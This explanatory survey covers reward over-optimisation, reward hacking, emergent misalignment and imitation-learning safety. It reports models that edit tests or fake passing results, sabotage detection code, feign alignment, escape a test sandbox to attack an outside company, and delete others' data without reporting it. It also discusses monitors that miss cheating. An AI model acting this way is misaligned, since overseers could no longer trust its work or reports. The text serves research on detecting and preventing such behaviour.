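The flaw hardly matters when choosing among ten answers, but among 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one exploits it, in which case such an answer is always chosen. An engineer who inspected 100 random answers beforehand would have had a 90% chance of missing the flaw. RL searches far more widely (R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers), and it makes high-scoring answers more common, including exploits that were rare at first.

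*Over-optimisation* begins when more optimisation starts to lower the true value. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Where the error comes from

Sometimes an engineer writes the wrong reward. The bonus for being near the doorway rewarded the robot for loitering there, and the penalty for running red lights in the Tartu simulation didn't stop the car from driving around the stop line. More data won't help, because the program computes exactly what the engineer wrote. Somebody has to notice the behaviour and rewrite the reward formula.

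A learned reward can be accurate on the examples people judged and wrong elsewhere. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may then score longer answers higher without limit. RL then produces answers longer than any that people compared, for which the rule no longer holds. Having people judge those new answers would correct the mistake.

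A model can also exploit an automated checker, even if its rule is sensible. If the rule is that code must pass certain tests, the model can edit the tests, or write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter this problem as they use RL to train models on software tasks. Human feedback can be exploited in the same way. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

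Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

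### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers need to know the true value of a policy's answers to see it get worse while its score improves, but asking people about every answer costs too much. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the results, and optimised a language model against each of these. They then checked the optimised models' answers with the gold model.

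They optimised with RL and with *best-of-n*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, so that $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. The curves that fitted best were

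$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues connect $\alpha$ with ordinary noise, which makes progress slower than the learned score suggests. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on.

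The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak gain is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. With a less robust reward model, for which $\beta$ is 0.4, the peak gain halves to 0.625 and comes at only 12 answers, after which choosing from more answers reduces the gain.

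The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve in this setting. But the gold model is a language model, so the experiment leaves out how human judgements differ from what people really want.

DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

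### What happens when there are few judgements

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training four times on the same ones changed nothing. The researchers couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of adding comparisons.

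Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the engineer allows, and $\sigma$ the spread of the answers' true values. Let $p$ be the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true value satisfies

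$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve grows only like $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, which is why the number of comparisons appears inside a logarithm.

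In practice, $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If $p$ is 1%, the rule allows a divergence of about 1.8 with 600 comparisons, roughly that of best-of-15 sampling. With 300,000 comparisons, it allows 8.0, or about best-of-8,000. The rule leaves out constants and the value of $p$ is invented, so only the difference between the two cases is meaningful. A team with few comparisons has to stop optimising much sooner, because further optimisation mostly selects for the reward model's mistakes.

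Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score across data sizes, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and only 57.1% for $M$ itself. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the judgements. It implies diminishing returns, since multiplying the data by 500 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

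The results for small datasets need careful interpretation because every question came with 300 comparisons, so the set of 600 covered only two questions. Spreading 600 comparisons over 600 questions might work better.

Fewer than 2,000 comparisons can sometimes be enough. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned from 700, though the rewards for their tasks were probably much simpler than a judgement of any possible text, and people kept comparing new behaviour during training.

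A reward learned from few judgements therefore helps less with scarce expert data than it first appears to. Training on it can make a policy better than its demonstrations, but only up to a point, and the learned score won't show when the policy stopped improving.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that exploiting errors in the reward can also cause damage beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. One cheat made the program quit early with a signal that the tests had passed.

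The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The researchers' explanation is that a model which cheats against instructions also learns to behave like something that ignores instructions, whereas permitted cheating does not teach it this.

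Because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats, the study doesn't show how often normal training would end this way. But it is much better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models, because it follows the same model through training. Faisal reports that Anthropic research published in August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

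Supervised fine-tuning, like RL, can teach a model to cheat. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 artificial tasks in which a model can cheat, with varying degrees of harm. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, models cheated much more often on tasks where cheating was more harmful. A team that clones a model's successful attempts without checking how they succeeded could therefore pass on cheating.

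### How often released models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

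The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
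| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be luck, but many of the smaller gaps could be. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

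These differences don't show that RL caused the cheating, because the models also differ in their pretraining data, size, supervised examples, RL tasks and safety training, and the tracker doesn't vary any of these separately. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the choice of developer explains little. A low rate could mean that a company used less RL, or used just as much with better-designed rewards. Separating these explanations would require training the same starting model with and without RL, or with sound and faulty rewards, and running the same tests on each version.

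Measured cheating rates also depend on the detection method. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read agents' reasoning and actions for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST likewise warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when a model uses one, although a model may still find others.

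### Remedies and their costs

#### Staying close to the starting policy

The commonest remedy is the KL penalty that GRPO also uses. If $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, $\hat{r}$ the learned reward and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives answer $y$ a probability of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat{r}(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is an exploit that scores 10, and the rest are ordinary answers that score 1. The optimised policy writes the exploit 89% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 8% of the time with $\lambda = 2$, and 2% of the time with $\lambda = 3$.

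The penalty for departing from the starting policy holds back discoveries as well as exploits. If an exploit and a brilliant answer are equally rare under the starting policy and receive the same reward, they will be equally rare after training. If the starting policy is a clone of mediocre experts, a strong penalty keeps the trained policy mediocre.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty improved the score no more than stopping the training early would have. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence, so a tight limit on divergence does not guarantee that behaviour will change little.

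#### Several reward models, and pessimism

Reward models trained from different random starting points tend to give similar scores to familiar answers, but may give different scores to strange ones. Suppose three such models score an ordinary answer 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2, and score an answer that exploits an error in the reward 2, 3 and 10. A program that ranks answers by their average score will prefer the exploit, 5.0 to 4.0, while one that uses the lowest score will prefer the ordinary answer, 3.9 to 2.

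Combining three reward models multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring, and it works only when the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same comparisons to score longer answers higher, they will all give a high score to an answer that is far too long. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

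Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism. As in offline RL, it also gives low scores to good but unusual answers. This drawback is greatest when judgements are scarce. With only a few hundred comparisons, nearly every answer is unfamiliar, so a pessimistic learner will hardly change its initial policy.

#### Fresh human labels

Instead of avoiding unfamiliar answers, a team can have people compare them during training and refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their RL curve. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and each round starts the curve afresh, the gain is

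$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain from a single reward model peaks at about 1.4, at a distance of 2.7, and falls to 0.6 by a distance of 6. With four rounds, the formula gives a gain of 4.8 at a distance of 6.

That is surely optimistic, because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances can simply be added. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. New labels also don't correct for ordinary noise or for raters who are fooled by the answers.

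The main drawback is that people have to stay available throughout training, as with DAgger. A team that can collect only 4,000 comparisons has to decide how many to hold back. If it uses them all at the start, it has none left for the answers that RL will produce later, but if it starts with 1,000, its first reward model may be little better than chance.

#### Stricter checks

When an agent can exploit a checker, engineers can hide some of the tests, put the scoring program where the agent can't reach it, or have a person or another model review the work. A stricter checker may also reject correct solutions in an unusual form. If the reviewer's verdict counts towards the reward, the agent can learn to exploit the reviewer's errors too. For example, if a tenth of all attempts cheat and the reviewer catches 95% of those, one attempt in 200 still earns full reward by cheating, and RL reinforces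 the kind of cheating that the reviewer misses.

Catching a cheat may not be enough to prevent more cheating when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's submission. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

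The cheating also carried over to new problems. When the record of earlier work was empty, 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The agents did this without further training, by copying an example they had seen, much as a clone copies whatever its demonstrations contain. A team that keeps rejected attempts in a shared record may therefore be supplying demonstrations of how to cheat.

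Tests before release can also miss the problem. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up in which a model can succeed only by breaking the rules.

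## Whether imitating people is safer

A policy that only copies people has no reward to exploit, so some researchers see imitation as a safer way to build very capable systems. They argue that a faithful copy does only what people might do, and since people rarely cause catastrophes, the copy will rarely cause one.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that imitation learning probably would not cause human extinction, the most extreme catastrophe. They observe that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept its extinction. Imitation learning searches for good imitations, and a system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of anyone.

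Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous anyway. Several of these suppose that a goal-seeking program forms inside the imitator. To predict how a person plans, the imitator has to do some planning, and a good enough planner might conclude that taking control is the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. If a planner inside the imitator works out which emails would get a computer built, the imitator would still have to send them, and nothing in the argument explains why it would.

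In a subtler version, the inner program imitates people well during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training the program's only useful function would be to pass on the output of the part that predicts what people do. A fixed connection could do that equally well, so training should replace the program with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

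Their conclusion doesn't show that imitation is safe in general, because people commit fraud, give bad medical advice and drive carelessly, and an imitator could learn to do the same. The conclusion also applies only to pure imitators, and the leading language models go through RL after learning to imitate.

### How faithful the copy has to be

Suppose people cause a disaster in one in a million runs of a task, and a copy departs from what they would have done in 1% of runs. The chance of a disaster in a run by the copy is then at most 0.0001% + 1%, or 1.0001%. Nearly all of this upper bound comes from copying errors, which people's good record does nothing to limit. Most of these errors may be harmless, but the argument gives no reason to expect that.

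The errors are also concentrated in situations that were rarely recorded. Driving records contain hardly any emergencies, so a model trained on them could match human drivers almost perfectly on average and still be unreliable in every emergency. It may also have learned the wrong cue, like the car that braked in response to its dashboard light.

An imitator may be unable to copy a person faithfully however much data it has. Paul Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so the robot matches the person only when it fails. The best imitation is therefore a robot that always fails, which matches the person 5% of the time, while one that always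 succeeds never does. The robot that always fails also has the lowest KL divergence from the person, at 3.0, compared with infinity for any robot that ever succeeds slowly.

A system trained to imitate people can also reproduce an action without the precautions that make it safe. For example, an anaesthetist who gives a large dose may stay to monitor the patient's breathing. If the records include the dose but not the monitoring, the system learns only to give the dose.

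### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

One remedy is to let the imitator act only where it knows what the expert might do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps many candidate models of the expert and updates the probability of each as it watches the expert act. It takes a candidate seriously if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that candidate and all the likelier ones. If $\Pi_\alpha$ is the set of these candidates and $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the imitator takes action $a$ with probability

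$$\pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, $\theta$, the imitator hands the decision to the expert.

Suppose two candidates remain for the expert at the doorway. One goes forward 90% of the time and left 10%, and the other goes forward 70% and left 30%. The imitator goes forward with probability 0.7, left with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. If the first candidate is correct, the robot goes left 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 12% of the time, compared with 10% for the expert. Whenever the correct candidate is in the set, the robot is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as the expert to take any given action, and it never takes an action the expert would never take.

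If $\alpha$ is small enough, the correct candidate very probably stays in the set forever. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda then prove an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the expert in charge. Unlike most earlier theory, the proof doesn't assume that the task can restart after a mistake, which matters because a catastrophe may make restarting impossible.

They also prove that the imitator asks the expert less and less often, because the cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite sum. The expert may still have to answer many questions. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ of asking at decision $t$ would satisfy this condition, but the expert would answer about 200 questions in the first 10,000 decisions and 2,000 in the first million.

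In a small simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Clients left if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of requests, and no clients left.

The general method requires far too much computation to run exactly, and it assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert. Its safety also depends on the expert always being available and making safe decisions.

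### When people are the problem

People's good record comes from ordinary life, where their power is limited and others can stop them. One commenter on the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore copies of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. Nobody can check this from the records of people's behavior, because they contain no one who suddenly gained power over everyone else.

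A copy can also act far more often than any person. If one in a million human decisions is disastrous, a perfect copy that makes a billion decisions a day will make about 1,000 disastrous ones daily.

Records of human behavior also contain bias, deceit and mistakes, and a model trained on them can learn faults beyond the ones they show. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

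Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as law or car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not cause it. On 44 test questions, a model trained on subtly wrong health advice gave misaligned answers 61.5% of the time, compared with 17.7% for one trained on insecure code.

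They trace the misalignment to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including fictional villains. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it became more active in all their misaligned models. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A model that acts more like such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so training it on bad advice makes it act more like the character in other ways too. A model trained to imitate what people might do can therefore also imitate the villains they write, and a few thousand flawed examples can change whom it imitates.

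Replacing imitation with RL does not avoid the problem. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned as well. Their flawed examples were also artificial. Fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

#### Diluting the flawed examples

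Wang and colleagues also reported some reassuring results. Mild misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code fell from 17.7% to 0.1% after only 35 training steps on correct code.

But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that those scores depend on the test questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

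Models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations showed the same pattern. With 20% insecure code, the model seemed almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked it to format them as Python text. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also left misalignment that appeared only with cues from code.

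The remedy that had worked best against the spread of cheating, telling a model during training that its bad behaviour is acceptable, has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that it removed misalignment on ordinary questions, but prompts resembling the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite of that instruction. This effect was weaker when the model had written its own training examples.

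Screening the data helps only if it detects what is harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data that looks harmless to an automated monitor can still teach a model misaligned behaviour.

### Seeking reward among things people might do

Pure imitation also gives up most of the improvement that a reward can bring. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a compromise called the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with the example of a program that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

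A quantilizer starts from a human-like policy $\gamma$ and ranks the possible actions by expected reward. It keeps the highest-ranked actions whose total probability under $\gamma$ is $q$, then samples one in proportion to its probability under $\gamma$. With $q = 0.01$, it acts as a person would on their best 1% of occasions, as measured by the reward. A similar, practical method is to clone only the best few per cent of demonstrations.

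Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the human-like policy, for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of when writing the reward. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the average reward is 2.7 standard deviations above the human-like policy's.

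In the previous section's example, one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks such an answer 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 10% of the time, and one with $q = 0.1$ does so 1% of the time.

A hundredfold increase in harm can still be unacceptable. For the average American driver, the guarantee would allow a police-reported crash about every 8,300 km. That is the worst case, in which every harmful action is among the top 1% by reward. If harm and reward are unrelated, the quantilizer does no more harm than the human-like policy.

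The guarantee also has to cover whole plans, because the risk factor multiplies across separate decisions. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ makes each of 20 decisions separately, the factor for the whole run can reach $2^{20}$, or about a million. In practice, $\gamma$ is a clone of human behavior and may not match it exactly. If the clone gives a one-in-10,000 chance to something people never do, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may do it one time in 100.

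### Why staying close to a clone can fail

Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence from a starting policy instead, which is a weaker restriction. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of 4.6 from its human-like policy and can raise the probability of an action from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. A policy that only has to keep its divergence below 4.6 can take the same action 38% of the time, because the KL divergence is an average over all the policy's actions.

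Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, also show that when the starting policy is itself an imitation, staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people would never delete a company's backups, but a clone trained on too little data to rule this out gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that deletes the backups just as often as the clone has a divergence of 0 from the clone but an infinite divergence from the people. A policy that always deletes them has a divergence from the clone of only log 1,000, or 6.9.

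Simple behaviour adds especially little to a policy's divergence from the imitator. When an imitator has no data on the expert in a new situation, it still assigns some probability to the expert doing something simple there. Once a policy has started a simple pattern, such as repeating one action, the imitator also predicts that the pattern will continue, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with an idealised imitator, a policy can switch to earning nearly the maximum reward after any simple event that has never happened before. The divergence this adds depends mainly on how briefly the event and the reward can be described. More human data leave fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, but this increases the added divergence extremely slowly.

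Hutter also co-wrote this paper, and its result is compatible with the argument that pure imitation is safe. If a clone has a one in 1,000 chance of taking a bad action, people who only sample from the clone will rarely see that action. RL searches for such actions and makes them common when they earn reward.

#### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the theory, Cohen and colleagues used RL to train a language model, Mixtral, to act as a teacher in a written conversation. Another copy of Mixtral played the student, and the teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over the conversation.

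With the higher limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the teacher fell silent. With the lower limit, the teacher was silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of cases at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one.

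A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The silences were no rarer in longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, so a low average divergence per token gives little protection.

Silence is a mild failure, and the theorem is about an imitator that is too demanding to build. The experiment also didn't test the claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple. One possible reply to the theory is that a learner that can work out what earns reward in a new situation should also be able to work out what people would normally do there. That may help with new events, but the teacher's failure happened in an ordinary conversation.

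Cohen and colleagues propose measuring a policy's divergence from an imitator that asks the expert for help when unsure. This imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does, provided the correct model of the expert is among its candidates. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the expert. The policy would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and nobody has yet found a computationally practical approximation good enough to test.

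*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes how penalizing a learner for diverging from a clone of the expert can backfire when the clone is overconfident. Suppose the clone outputs a bell curve over steering angles, and the learner's average angle is 0.1 radians away from the clone's. If the clone's curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, this difference adds 0.5 to the divergence. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it adds 50. Far from the demonstrations, a clone can be badly wrong and still have a very narrow curve, so the penalty pulls the learner towards a bad guess where it most needs to depart from the clone.

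### Stating the danger in the reward

The opposite view is that designers should specify which outcomes are bad instead of relying on a model to learn this by imitation. Recordings of careful drivers contain hardly any crashes, so they show only indirectly that crashes are bad. In the Waymo study, simple penalties for collisions and leaving the road helped most on the hardest segments.

Christiano also ends up favouring maximisation, even when the aim is to imitate. For example, a person could rate how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The rater would presumably prefer a slow, stable stack of blocks to a perfect copy of the collapse. But the robot would then be maximising a score again, and could exploit the rater's errors.

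An explicit reward also covers only the harms that someone thought to include. The self-play car in Tartu was penalized for hitting pedestrians, but it did not learn to give way reliably. Human drivers mostly give way without anyone having to define the behavior.

Engineers can test a collision penalty by simulating thousands of crashes and correcting the formula when it fails. They have no comparable way to test a penalty for seizing control of humanity, so only theory supports either the claim that such a penalty would work or the claim that a system trained to imitate people would never seize control.
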